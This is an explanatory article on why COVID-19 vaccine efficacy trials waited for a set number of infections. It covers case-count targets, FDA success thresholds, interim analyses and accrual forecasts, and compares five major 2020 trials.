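# Event-driven vaccine trials: why COVID-19 efficacy results waited for infections, and what could shorten the wait

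## What an event-driven vaccine trial waits for

An event-driven vaccine trial is a clinical trial whose main analysis begins when a set number of participants have caught the disease, whatever the date. Its length therefore depends on how fast the disease spreads among participants. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* describes most vaccine efficacy trials as event based. According to *Estimation and interpretation of vaccine efficacy in COVID-19 randomized clinical trials* (2022), the four best-known COVID-19 vaccine trials used this design: those of Pfizer and BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Oxford, and Janssen, the vaccine arm of Johnson & Johnson.

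These were Phase 3 trials, the last and largest stage of testing before a regulator decides whether to allow a vaccine. Smaller trials come first, to choose the dose, check that the vaccine provokes an immune response and identify common side effects. A Phase 3 trial measures whether vaccinated people fall ill less often.

### How a trial measures protection

Investigators randomly assign volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, an inert injection such as salt water. With tens of thousands of volunteers, randomisation spreads nurses, students, cautious pensioners and residents of badly hit towns about evenly between the two groups, so investigators can attribute a difference in illness to the vaccine.

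Blinding protects that comparison. Neither the participants nor the staff who assess them know who had which injection. Someone who knew she had the vaccine might go out more, or ignore a cough that a placebo recipient would report. The company running the trial is normally blinded too. Its staff can see the running total of illnesses, but not how many occurred in each group. During the trial, only a data monitoring committee of independent experts sees that split.

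A participant counts as a case only if, during the counting period, they meet the trial's written case definition, which for COVID-19 meant symptoms plus a positive laboratory test. *A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial Protocols* (Oloo, 2020) compared five of these definitions and found that they differed. Under Pfizer's protocol, a sore throat and a positive test made a case. Under Moderna's, a sore throat needed a second symptom such as fever or headache, although a cough was enough as the only symptom. Janssen's main count excluded mild illness. A trial with a looser definition accumulates cases faster, but more of them are mild.

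Vaccine efficacy (VE) is the proportional reduction in the risk of disease among the vaccinated compared with the placebo group:

VE = 1 − (risk in the vaccine group ÷ risk in the placebo group)

Suppose a trial gives 10,000 people the vaccine and 10,000 a placebo. During the trial, 100 placebo recipients fall ill, so that group's attack rate (the share who fall ill over a stated period) is 1%. In the vaccine group 20 people fall ill, or 0.2%. Efficacy is 1 − 0.2/1.0, which is 80%. Only one vaccinated person in 500 fell ill, not one in five, because efficacy measures the reduction in risk relative to the placebo group. Real trials often compare illnesses per year of observation instead of shares, because people join on different days, but for a rare disease with a steady infection rate the two methods give nearly the same figure.

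Chance also affects who falls ill, so statisticians report the estimate with a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of efficacies that are plausible given the data. Regulators pay particular attention to the lower bound of that range.

In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the main efficacy analysis covered 36,523 people with no sign of earlier infection. Of these, 170 (about one in 215) became cases, the events the trial counted. There were 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gave an efficacy of 95%, with an interval from 90.3% to 97.6%.

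The proportion is so small because vaccine trials enrol healthy people and nobody deliberately exposes them to the disease. As Janani, Phillips and colleagues (2024) point out in *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design*, these participants may never contract it. If a vaccinated man stays well, the vaccine may have protected him, or he may never have been near an infectious person. The investigators cannot tell which, so they learn almost nothing about efficacy from his good health. In the example above, making both groups ten times larger but keeping the same 100 and 20 illnesses would leave the estimate at 80% and barely change the uncertainty around it.

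The trial enrols people who stay well mainly because no one knows in advance which few participants will fall ill. Those who stay well also supply the safety data and establish how many people were at risk in each group.

### Ending on a date or at a count

A trial's planners can stop collecting data after a fixed period, such as a year, and analyse whatever has happened by then, or they can wait until a fixed number of cases has occurred.

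The difference matters for statistical power, the probability that the trial succeeds if the vaccine is as good as assumed. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (van Eijk, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) explains why for trials in a fatal nerve disease, where the events are deaths, but the same statistics apply to vaccine trials. To work out how many people to enrol, a planner divides the number of events needed by the probability that any one participant has an event. The number of events needed depends only on the size of the effect the planner hopes to detect, the ratio in which the trial splits people between treatment and placebo, the power wanted and the tolerated risk of a false positive. The probability of an event depends on nearly everything else, including how fast people enrol, how many drop out and how common the event is. Planners get these quantities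 wrong, but a trial that runs until it has the required number of events still reaches its intended power.

If 1% of the placebo group falls ill each year, a trial with 15,000 people in each group and a vaccine of 60% efficacy gathers 210 cases a year (150 on placebo and 60 on vaccine). It reaches a target of 150 cases in just under nine months, not counting the time spent on enrolment and injections. If the true rate is 0.5%, the trial needs about 17 months. If it closed after nine months at that lower rate, it would have about 80 cases and much less chance of a clear answer.

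Trials of BCG, the century-old tuberculosis vaccine, against COVID-19 illustrate the problem. Noble, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the Results of Trials of BCG Vaccination for Protection Against COVID-19*, reviewed 11 of them, with follow-up of between 3 and 15 months. Published sample size calculations commonly overestimated how many people would fall ill, and the trials' case totals ranged from 7 to 244. One Brazilian trial followed 138 health workers for 180 days and ended with 8 cases in the BCG group and 11 in the control group, a split compatible with a useful vaccine, a useless one or a slightly harmful one. Most of the BCG trials were also small, which complicates the comparison with the 2020 vaccine trials. Still, the Brazilian investigators could not make up the shortfall in cases under a calendar deadline.

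Infection rates are especially hard to predict during an epidemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, advised COVID-19 trial sponsors that assuming a background rate was impractical and might be counterproductive, because rates varied by day and by place and changed with distancing and quarantine. CEPI recommended a design whose statistical power depends on the number of cases rather than the number of people enrolled. Researchers had the same problem with Ebola in West Africa, where the epidemic was shrinking while they planned their trials. *Estimating the probability of demonstrating vaccine efficacy in the declining Ebola epidemic* calls sample sizes based on a fixed incidence inappropriate in such conditions.

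Nobody knows in advance when an event-driven trial will end. In a trial of a COVID-19 nasal spray, *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD*, the investigators planned an interim analysis (an early look at the unblinded data) at 75 cases and a final one at 150, but infections rose so suddenly that the total passed 150 before they could carry out the first. Other trials may take much longer. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* sets the same target of 150 cases for a disease that appears in brief, scattered outbreaks, and allows for a trial that lasts several years and spans more than one outbreak. The sponsor of such a trial cannot fix a budget or tell volunteers how long they may remain on a placebo.

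Some trials combine a case target with a time limit. The protocol in *Phase 2b placebo-controlled trial of M72/AS01E candidate vaccine to prevent active tuberculosis* allowed the main analysis either at 21 cases or once participants had completed 24 months of follow-up. This limits the wait, but the trial may have less power than intended.

Waiting for a set number of cases corrects for a wrong guess about the infection rate, but not for a wrong guess about the vaccine's efficacy. If planners choose a target suited to 60% efficacy and the true figure is 45%, the trial will reach its target with too few cases to give a clear result.

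### The intervals inside a two-dose trial

Waiting for infections takes up only part of a trial. A two-dose trial has seven intervals, several of which overlap because volunteers join over weeks or months. The earliest recruits can become cases before others have had their first injection.

1. Enrolment lasts until the trial sites have found, screened and injected enough volunteers; Pfizer and BioNTech randomised 43,548 people at 152 sites between 27 July and 14 November 2020.
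2. The vaccine's dosing schedule fixes the gap between doses, which was 21 days for Pfizer's vaccine and 28 for Moderna's.
3. The days before cases begin to count depend on how long the sponsor allows for immunity to build and for infections caught earlier to show themselves: 7 days after the second dose in Pfizer's protocol, 14 in Moderna's.
4. Case accrual, the build-up of cases among participants, depends on how many people are under observation, how often they catch the disease, how broad the case definition is and how many cases the protocol requires (about 150 in the main 2020 trials).
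5. Regulators set the minimum safety follow-up, the time participants must spend under observation after vaccination, and it runs alongside case accrual.
6. Laboratory confirmation takes as long as the participant needs to report symptoms and the trial staff need to take a swab, test it and check the illness against the case definition.
7. Analysis lasts while statisticians clean the records and run the comparison they specified in advance, and while the data monitoring committee reviews the result.

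Even routine choices affected how soon participants with symptoms were tested. According to Oloo's comparison, Moderna's protocol called for a test as soon as a participant had a cough or fever, but only after 48 hours of a headache or chills. Most of the trials backed by the US government had participants report symptoms in electronic diaries on their phones, which got them tested sooner, according to Mena Lora, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*.

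The gap between doses and the uncounted days after vaccination together set a minimum length for the trial. Pfizer's first recruit could not become a countable case until 28 days after the first injection. The delay was 42 days for Moderna's vaccine and about 14 for Janssen's, which was a single dose. Mena Lora and colleagues describe planners who expected to reach about 150 cases about six months after enrolment began, and who knew that the timing would depend on the infection rate. Most of those six months went to enrolling people and waiting for them to fall ill.

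Even the minimum wait is partly a choice. *Estimation and interpretation of vaccine efficacy in COVID-19 randomized clinical trials* reconstructed the Pfizer data from published curves and found that illness was similar in the two groups for about 14 days after the first dose, then diverged. This suggests that protection began two weeks before Pfizer started counting cases. Excluding the earlier cases removed roughly 94 from the placebo group and 41 from the vaccine group, or 34% and 82% of their respective totals. None of the four companies explained in its protocol why it chose the length of its delay, although the World Health Organization recommends giving a reason.

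Counting cases from an earlier point would have reached the required number sooner, but it would also have changed what the trial measured. Pfizer's vaccine had an efficacy of 52% between the first and second doses, so including those early cases would have lowered the estimate. The company would have had a quicker answer about people who were only partly immunised. There is a decent case for the rule the trial used, though it was a choice.

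Investigators cannot count illnesses that have not happened or make a virus spread faster through a town. But sponsors and regulators do decide how many cases to require, which illnesses qualify, where to recruit, when to look at the data and whether to rely on natural infection at all. The question is whether different choices could shorten the wait for cases. If they could, some of the months spent waiting in 2020 were avoidable. If not, greater intelligence, human or artificial, can speed up only the work around the wait.

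## Setting the number of cases

Most of the companies behind the main COVID-19 trials of 2020 planned to wait for about 150 cases. That number follows from a success standard published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a guess about how well the vaccines would work, and a short statistical calculation.

### Two conditions for success

In June 2020, the FDA set out its efficacy standard in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. The efficacy estimate from a placebo-controlled trial should be at least 50%, and the lower bound of its confidence interval should be above 30%. The same standard applied to any interim analysis meant to detect success early.

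The guidance was not legally binding, but the FDA seemed to be setting a precedent by naming an efficacy figure at all, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that vaccine experts disagreed about whether 50% was too low or too demanding. The World Health Organization recommended the same two figures. They are meant to ensure that vaccines in wide use do more good than harm, according to Fleming, Krause and colleagues (2021) in *COVID-19 vaccine trials*.

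The first condition concerns the size of the effect, and the second concerns its certainty. If a trial ends with 10 cases in the vaccine group and 20 in the placebo group, the estimate is 50%, which meets the first condition. But the interval runs from about −7% to 77%, so the vaccine may do nothing. With 150 cases and the same estimate, the lower bound is about 30%, according to Fleming and colleagues' figures, so the two conditions are almost equally hard to meet at that total.

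Above 150 cases, the 50% estimate is the harder condition to meet. A trial with 500 cases and an estimate of 42% would fail even though its lower bound would be just over 30%. A vaccine whose true efficacy is exactly 50% has roughly an even chance of producing an estimate of 50% or more, and waiting for more cases does not improve those odds.

The FDA has since dropped both numbers. Its October 2023 revision asks only that sponsors justify the estimate and the lower bound appropriately.

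In that revision, the FDA left its recommended definition of a case unchanged. Sponsors of a new COVID-19 vaccine must therefore argue for their own threshold, and the number of cases depends on what the agency accepts. This became a practical matter again in May 2025, when FDA leaders called for yearly placebo-controlled trials in healthy people aged 50 to 64. A commentary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia criticises the proposal.

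### From the standard to a count

Suppose the two groups are the same size and a placebo recipient's risk of falling ill is 1%. With a vaccine of efficacy VE, a vaccinated person's risk is 1% × (1 − VE). The vaccine group's expected share of all cases is therefore:

share = (1 − VE) ÷ [(1 − VE) + 1] = (1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

The 1% cancels out, so planners can set the number of cases without knowing the infection rate. The probability that a new case is in the vaccine group is 41% if the vaccine's efficacy is 30%, 29% if it is 60%, and 5% if it is 95%. The trial has to run until there are enough cases for statisticians to distinguish a 29% share, which indicates 60% efficacy, from a 41% share, which indicates 30%.

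Trial designers also have to decide how often the trial may reach the wrong conclusion. They usually choose a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, meaning that a vaccine with only 30% efficacy would pass at most one time in 40. They usually set power at 90%, so a vaccine with a true efficacy of 60% would pass nine times in ten.

The calculation uses the ratio of the two groups' risks. As Wei, Wang and Yin (2022) show in *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, the variance of that ratio's logarithm is roughly 1/(vaccine cases) + 1/(placebo cases). From this comes the standard formula for the total number of cases, D, where q is the vaccine group's share of them:

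D = (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ [q × (1 − q) × (ln 0.4 − ln 0.7)²]

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% error rate and the 1.28 to 90% power. The risk ratio is 0.4 for a vaccine with 60% efficacy and 0.7 for one with 30%. The numerator is about 10.5, and the squared difference between the logarithms of the two risk ratios is about 0.313.

At 60% efficacy, q is 0.29 and the formula gives 164 cases. Textbook versions often set q at 0.5, which gives 134, but cases split evenly only if the vaccine has no effect. An uneven split requires more cases because the group with fewer cases contributes most of the variance, about 70% when there are 47 cases in the vaccine group and 117 in the placebo group.

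A more careful calculation gives 150 cases, using the case split expected for a 30% effective vaccine to control false positives and the split for a 60% effective vaccine to set the power. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* also pairs 150 cases with 90% power under the same assumptions. In the earlier example of a trial with 15,000 people in each group and 210 cases a year, waiting for 164 cases instead of 134 would take about seven weeks longer.

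The assumed efficacy affects the required number of cases far more than the choice of formula does. The table uses the more careful calculation and assumes a single analysis, with no interim looks.

| True efficacy | Vaccine group's expected share of cases | Cases for a 90% chance of a lower bound above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | about 400 |
| 60% | 0.29 | about 150 |
| 70% | 0.23 | about 70 |
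| 80% | 0.17 | about 35 |
| 95% | 0.05 | about 12 |

Mena Lora and colleagues describe the five trials backed by the US government as designed for an efficacy of 50% to 60%, with a lower bound of 30%. By this arithmetic, 150 cases are enough if the vaccine's efficacy is 60%, but a vaccine with 50% efficacy would fail to clear the lower bound more often than not.

The 30% floor also increases the number of cases a trial needs. If the FDA had required only proof that efficacy was above 0%, the even-split formula would have given 50 cases instead of 134. A regulator might reasonably reject that weaker standard, since a vaccine that prevents very little disease could meet it. The FDA did allow a lower bound between 0% and 30% for secondary questions, provided that the vaccine had already passed on the main one.

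### The price of looking early

Sponsors usually have the cases in the vaccine and placebo groups compared at least once before the last case occurs. Each extra look raises the probability that a weak vaccine will appear good by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single analysis, which keeps the overall error rate at 2.5%.

Pfizer's protocol for its trial with BioNTech scheduled four interim looks before a final analysis at 164 cases. The company later dropped the first interim look. The last two columns give the probability that the trial would first succeed at each look.

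| Total cases | Success requires a split (vaccine : placebo) no worse than | Efficacy at that split | Chance if true efficacy is 60% | Chance if true efficacy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 : 26 | 76.9% | 15.0% | 72.2% |
| 62 | 15 : 47 | 68.1% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| 92 | 25 : 67 | 62.7% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| 120 | 35 : 85 | 58.8% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| 164 | 53 : 111 | 52.3% | 22.0% | under 0.1% |

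Pfizer used a Bayesian method, which starts with a stated belief about the vaccine and updates it as cases arrive. The starting belief centred on 30% efficacy but counted for no more than fewer than two cases would, so the trial data soon outweighed it. To succeed at an interim analysis, the trial had to show a probability above 99.5% that efficacy exceeded 30%. The threshold at the final analysis was 98.6%.

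With a single analysis at 164 cases, a conventional test at the 2.5% significance level would allow up to 54 cases in the vaccine group, and a vaccine with 60% efficacy would pass about 90% of the time. Pfizer's plan allowed 53, and the same vaccine's overall chance of success was 86.6%. Part of the difference comes from rules for abandoning the trial if the vaccine looked hopeless, which would stop about 5% of trials of a 60% vaccine. In exchange for the lower overall chance, the plan gave that vaccine a 64.5% chance of succeeding by the 120th case.

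A sponsor can check for efficacy early and lose little power at the final analysis by setting a stricter threshold for early success. The Marburg design has two interim looks, at 50 and 100 cases, and uses the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which reserves most of the permitted false-positive risk for the end. A vaccine would need an estimated efficacy of at least 80% to succeed at 50 cases, but only 59% at 100. The drawback is that a moderately good vaccine is less likely to succeed early.

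### When seven cases are enough

If every case in a trial so far has occurred in the placebo group, seven cases are enough to reject 30% efficacy in a one-sided test at 2.5%. If the vaccine had only 30% efficacy, each case would have a 0.588 chance of occurring in the placebo group. The probability of six in a row would be 0.588⁶, or 0.041, which is above the 2.5% threshold. The probability of seven in a row would be 0.024, which is below it. With seven cases, the efficacy estimate is 100%, and the exact 95% interval has a lower bound of about 31%.

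If even one vaccinated person falls ill, the trial needs 12 cases in total, split 1 to 11, to pass the same test. A vaccine with 95% efficacy would produce a split at least that good in about 89% of trials with 12 cases.

In the trial with 15,000 people per group and a 1% annual attack rate on placebo, 12 cases would occur within about four weeks of counting if the vaccine had 95% efficacy, while 150 cases would take nearly nine months if it had 60% efficacy. This arithmetic supports the claim that better drugs make trials fast, at least for the part spent counting cases.

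But the sponsor benefits only if the protocol lets the trial stop early. If the target is fixed at 150 cases, a better vaccine lengthens the trial because it prevents the cases that the investigators are waiting for, and the 95% vaccine would take more than 11 months. Interim looks let a sponsor that does not know the efficacy in advance plan for 60% and still finish quickly if it is 95%.

A trial that compares two vaccines can also take a long time, even if it needs few cases. Sponsors may have to run such a trial once a good vaccine exists and a placebo is hard to justify. Fleming and colleagues calculate that 34 cases could show that a new vaccine is not unacceptably worse than one of 95% efficacy, if the two are equally good. But with both groups protected, only about 15 cases a year would occur among the same 30,000 people, so the trial would take more than two years.

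### What the extra cases buy

Seven or 12 cases can show that efficacy exceeds 30%, but they can't give a precise estimate of it. Wei and colleagues calculated the median width of the 95% interval for vaccines of 50% to 100% efficacy. With the exact method, it was 124 percentage points at 10 cases, 36 at 60, 27 at 100 and 11 at 500. A health ministry choosing between vaccines, or deciding whether nursing homes can relax their precautions, needs a narrower interval than 10 cases can give. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases, so each additional case narrows the interval less as the total grows.

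The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few cases. The FDA's standard refers to a lower bound, which statisticians can calculate in several ways. An exact 95% interval puts the lower bound above the true efficacy no more than 2.5% of the time. Using Pfizer's starting belief, Wei and colleagues found that this error rate could reach 6.2% at 10 cases in the worst scenario they tried, and 3.2% at 500. This is a reason to distrust a narrow pass on very few cases, though not Pfizer's success thresholds, which the company calibrated separately.

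Governments wanted vaccines mainly to prevent hospitalizations and deaths, but efficacy against severe disease was harder to measure because most cases in the trials were mild or moderate. The FDA warned that a vaccine might work much better against severe illness than against mild illness, and asked sponsors to consider making their trials large enough to test severe disease formally. If one case in 20 is severe, 150 cases include only seven or eight severe ones, and waiting for 150 severe cases would take 20 times as long at the same infection rate. According to the review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, investigators counted any confirmed case of COVID-19 because demanding proof against severe disease or death would have required far more participants and could have delayed the answer. The trials suggested that the vaccines made illness less severe, but there were too few cases to be sure.

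The seven-case calculation also applies to severe disease. If a trial records seven severe cases, all in the placebo group, that alone is fair evidence that efficacy against severe disease exceeds 30%. The handful of severe cases that a 150-case trial happens to produce can therefore be enough to answer the secondary question if the vaccine is very good, but not if it is mediocre.

Efficacy in older people is similarly difficult to estimate. The FDA wanted trials to include enough elderly people and people with other illnesses to assess the vaccine in both groups. Nearly a quarter of the people in Moderna's trial were 65 or over, according to Mena Lora and colleagues. If they fell ill at the same rate as other participants, a 150-case trial would include about 35 cases among them. With 10 of those cases in the vaccine group and 25 in the placebo group, estimated efficacy would be 60%, with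 an interval from about 17% to 81%. In practice the count could be lower, since many older people were avoiding company in 2020. Dividing the 35 cases further by sex, ethnicity or diabetes would leave too few in each group for a useful estimate.

A doctor who asks whether the vaccine works in 80-year-olds with heart disease will usually get an answer based on the trial's overall result, antibody levels in that group and the lack of any obvious sign that the vaccine fails in them. Regulators accept this because the alternative is to run a separate trial for each kind of patient.

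Safety evidence depends on how many people receive the vaccine and how long they are observed, not on how many catch the disease. The FDA's 2023 revision says the safety database for a preventive vaccine typically includes at least 3,000 vaccinated people. The 2020 guidance also asked sponsors to keep monitoring participants for COVID-19, ideally for at least one to two years, to see whether protection fades and whether the vaccine makes later infections worse. Four weeks of follow-up would be too short to determine either, even if the split in cases between the vaccine and placebo groups were already convincing.

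### Choosing which illnesses count

The FDA gave companies considerable room to count cases faster by using a looser case definition. It accepted either confirmed COVID-19 or confirmed infection, with or without symptoms, as the main outcome. It also recommended that every trial report, as a main or secondary outcome, cases with a positive test and at least one of 11 symptoms, ranging from fever and breathlessness to a runny nose and diarrhoea. But most US-backed trials required two or more symptoms for their main count.

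Suppose that counting milder illnesses doubles the number of placebo cases. If the vaccine prevents 60% of both the mild cases and the others, the trial reaches 150 cases in half the time. If it prevents only 40% of the mild ones, overall efficacy drops to 50%. Cases then arrive about twice as fast, but the trial needs 400 instead of 150 for a 90% chance of a lower bound above 30%, so the wait grows by about a quarter. Even with 400 cases, the estimate would fall below 50% about half the time, so a vaccine that would probably have passed under the narrower definition has poor odds of passing under the broader one.

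A broader definition therefore saves time only if the vaccine works nearly as well against the added illnesses. Sponsors did not know whether it would when they wrote their protocols. A company that expects strong protection against severe illness but weak protection against cold-like illness has good reason to choose a narrower definition, even though cases will take longer to accumulate.

Counting infections without symptoms takes this furthest. Participants need regular swabs, or blood tests for antibodies to parts of the virus that the vaccine does not contain, so that investigators don't mistake the response to vaccination for an infection. Even a very accurate test produces false cases at this scale. If 30,000 people take a weekly swab and the test is wrongly positive once in 10,000 times, the trial gains three false cases a week, or 78 in six months. These are split about equally between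 the two groups, which lowers the efficacy estimate. Repeat testing would remove many of them, but at further cost. Testing only people with symptoms avoids most false cases because it requires far fewer tests.

A test can also make a vaccine look better than it is if it misses a larger share of infections among vaccinated people than among placebo recipients, a problem Wei and colleagues examined. In groups of equal size, 30 vaccine cases and 100 placebo cases mean an efficacy of 70%. If the test finds all 100 placebo cases but only 27 of the 30 vaccine cases, the estimate rises to 73%. If it misses the same proportion in both groups, the estimate stays correct but the trial takes longer.

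A regulator may also give less credit for preventing infection than for preventing disease. The Marburg design allows for infection as the main outcome among people such as miners who work in bat caves, because investigators might wait years for enough of them to fall ill. This would give the sponsor a result sooner, but the trial's statisticians expected it to support, at best, a provisional approval requiring the company to run further effectiveness studies to show that the vaccine prevents disease.

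## Forecasting how long the cases will take

Once a sponsor has fixed its target, it needs to forecast when the trial will get there. It uses the forecast to decide how many people to enrol, how many sites to open and when to tell a regulator to expect data. For a single day, the calculation is short:

cases per day = daily risk × [placebo participants at risk + (1 − VE) × vaccinated participants at risk]

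The daily risk is the probability that an unprotected participant becomes a case on that day. Multiplying it by (1 − VE), where VE is vaccine efficacy, gives the risk for a vaccinated participant. At 60% efficacy, ten vaccinated participants would have as many cases, on average, as four placebo recipients. Planners add up the expected cases for each day to forecast the total for the trial.

### Who controls each term

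The daily risk depends mostly on the epidemic, which sponsors can't control, but they can change the figure for their own participants through their choice of sites, volunteers and case definition. In Pfizer's trial, placebo recipients aged 16 to 55 fell ill at a rate of 92 per 1,000 person-years (equivalent to 1,000 people observed for one year), compared with 49 among those over 55. If all placebo recipients had fallen ill at the younger group's rate, the same amount of observation would have produced about 204 placebo cases instead of 162. But a trial of only younger adults would have provided little information about the people most likely to die of COVID-19.

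Planners can roughly estimate the daily risk from public case counts. The US total rose from about 16 million on 11 December 2020 to about 27 million on 17 February 2021, or roughly one new case a day for every 2,000 residents. That figure needs correcting because official counts missed people who never took a test and included some who had no symptoms. Volunteers may also be more careful than their neighbours, or have jobs that expose them more.

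A sponsor chooses how many people to enrol, but fewer are at risk of becoming a countable case on any given day. Some are waiting for their second dose or for their counting period to begin, some have already had the infection and some have dropped out. Of the 43,548 people in Pfizer's trial, 34,922 contributed countable time to the main analysis. In Janssen's trial, 10% of those injected already had signs of infection, according to the FDA's (2021) briefing document for its outside advisers. Recruiting in a badly hit town raises the daily risk of infection but also brings in more people the trial cannot count because they have already been infected.

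The number of cases depends on VE and on how the sponsor divides volunteers between vaccine and placebo. AstraZeneca's US-led trial and Novavax's trial put two people in the vaccine group for every one on placebo. Compared with an even split of the same number of volunteers, this yields 14% fewer cases if VE is 60% and 30% fewer if VE is 95%.

### A worked example

Suppose a trial has 30,000 participants, split equally between vaccine and placebo and all at risk from the first day, and 0.75% of the placebo group develops COVID-19 over six months. That is about 113 cases. The vaccine group adds another 45 if the vaccine has 60% efficacy, for a total of 158, or about 6 if it has 95% efficacy, for a total of 118. At these rates, the trial reaches 150 cases in 5.7 months with the weaker vaccine and 7.6 months with the stronger one.

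At 60% efficacy, halving the attack rate doubles the wait to 11.4 months, and doubling the rate cuts the wait to 2.9 months. Doubling enrolment to 60,000 also gives 2.9 months, because the equation multiplies the daily risk by the number of people.

But sponsors cannot enrol everyone on one day, and trials do not count cases that occur soon after the first injection. The last column of this table assumes that the original sites enrol 10,000 people a month, a little below Pfizer's average of about 12,000. It also assumes that cases count only from 42 days after a person's first injection, as in Moderna's trial.

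| Change to the example (60% efficacy) | Months to 150 cases if everyone is at risk from day one | Months to 150 cases with gradual enrolment and a 42-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Half the attack rate | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Twice the attack rate | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 60,000 people from the same sites | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 60,000 people from twice as many sites | 2.9 | 5.7 |

With Pfizer's 28-day delay, each figure in the last column would be about two weeks shorter.

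Keeping the same sites open until they have enrolled twice as many people saves only about six weeks. When the trial reaches 150 cases, about 1,400 of the most recent recruits are still inside their 42-day wait and have added no cases to the count. Opening twice as many sites saves nearly three months, the same as doubling the attack rate, if the new sites start when the old ones do and recruit at the same rate.

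The fixed 42-day delay also makes up a larger share of the wait when the disease spreads quickly. Its share rises from a tenth at half the attack rate to nearly a quarter at twice the attack rate.

### When the infection rate changes

The example assumes a steady infection rate, which epidemics rarely have. Suppose again that everyone is at risk from the first day, but that the daily risk starts at one in 24,000 and doubles every 30 days. At 60% efficacy, the trial then reaches 150 cases in about 70 days. If the daily risk instead halves every 30 days, the case count levels off at about 37 and the trial never reaches 150.

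A sponsor also has to forecast infection rates weeks ahead. Someone who joins a trial like Moderna's in August cannot count as a case until late September or October, so the August infection rate is useful mainly for predicting the autumn rate.

Chance adds much less uncertainty than the infection rate does. If planners knew the daily risk exactly, the time to reach 150 cases would fall within 16% of the forecast in about 95% of trials. In the steady example, that is roughly a month either way. An infection rate half as high as expected would add nearly six months.

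### Forecast and outcome in 2020

Under the table's assumptions about enrolment and delay, the US planners' forecast of about 150 cases in six months would have required a placebo attack rate of nearly 1.4% over six months, not 0.75%, and the actual rate was higher than both.

Moderna's trial began on 27 July 2020, according to *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies*. Its target was 151 cases. In its briefing document on the vaccine, the FDA (2020) reported 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November. If cases accumulated evenly between those dates, the trial passed its target around 15 November, 16 weeks after it began and more than two months earlier than the planners had forecast.

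The trial added more cases in the two weeks after 7 November than in all the time before. No participant could become a countable case until 7 September. The trial averaged 1.6 cases a day over the next two months, then 7.2 a day over the following two weeks. (Some of the later cases may have been illnesses from before 7 November that took time to confirm.) Part of the increase came from participants completing their second dose and the two-week wait after it. A placebo recipient's daily risk also more than doubled, from about one in 5,000 to about one in 1,900, according to a rough estimate based on the follow-up times in the FDA's document.

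Pfizer's trial began on the same day as Moderna's. The journal Science reported that cases among the trial's participants started at one or two a day and reached ten or more a day as the autumn wave grew. Most of the trial's sites were in the United States, where infections were rising fast.

Pfizer's public forecasts show how hard the timing was to predict. On 29 September, its chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still projecting preliminary results by the end of October. On 27 October, the trial had fewer than the 32 cases needed for its first planned look, although almost 36,000 participants had received their second dose, as Bloomberg News reported in *Pfizer COVID vaccine trial hasn't reached analysis milestone*. By 8 November, the trial had 94 cases. The epidemic was accelerating less than that jump suggests, because the companies had left some swabs untested while they agreed a new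 schedule of looks with the FDA.

BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, had also prepared for a much longer wait. Its chief executive, Ugur Sahin, told Science that the plan to look at the data after 32 cases was based on a conservative assumption about how fast the virus would spread. He did not want to wait for the next 30 cases if they were going to take months.

Without the autumn wave, they might have taken about that long. Starting from 32 cases on 27 October, a trial adding two cases a day would have reached Pfizer's target of 164 around New Year. At one case a day, it would have taken until early March, and at ten a day, about two weeks.

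In Pfizer's final data, the 162 placebo cases occurred over 2,222 person-years of countable observation, a rate of 73 per 1,000 person-years. The worked example's attack rate is equivalent to 15 per 1,000, which would have produced 33 placebo cases over the same observation time.

### Five trials compared

The table gives the main figures for five large trials. The date of the first efficacy result is that of the data monitoring committee's review for Pfizer, the data cut-off for Moderna and Janssen, and the public announcement for AstraZeneca and Novavax.

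| Trial | Began | Participants (vaccine : placebo) | Planned count | First efficacy result | Cases at primary analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | 43,548 (1:1) | 164 | 94 cases, 8 November 2020 | 170 |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | 30,418 (1:1) | 151 | 95 cases, 7 November 2020 | 196 |
| AstraZeneca (US-led) | August 2020 | 32,450 (2:1) | about 150 | 141 cases, March 2021 | 203 |
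| Janssen | September 2020 | 44,325 (1:1) | about 150, with analysis possible from 42 | 464 cases, 22 January 2021 | 464 |
| Novavax | late December 2020 | 29,868 (2:1) | about 150 | 77 cases, June 2021 | 77 |

Pfizer and Moderna started on the same day and reached almost the same case count within a day of each other, although the accrual equation predicts that Pfizer should have been well ahead. Its trial had 43% more participants, began counting each person's cases two weeks sooner and used a looser case definition, so the epidemic alone probably didn't set the two trials' speed.

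The untested swabs explain some of the discrepancy, but the choice of volunteers probably explains more. According to the FDA, 82% of Moderna's participants were at occupational risk of infection, and a quarter of all participants were healthcare workers. Moderna's placebo recipients fell ill at a rate of roughly 100 per 1,000 person-years of countable time, against Pfizer's 73. These rates are not quite comparable, because Moderna's longer delay put more of its countable time in the worst weeks of the autumn.

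The first efficacy result from AstraZeneca's US-led trial came more than four months after Pfizer's, even though the trial's placebo group had a higher infection rate than Pfizer's. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* gives a placebo rate of 119 per 1,000 person-years, over follow-up that ran to July 2021.

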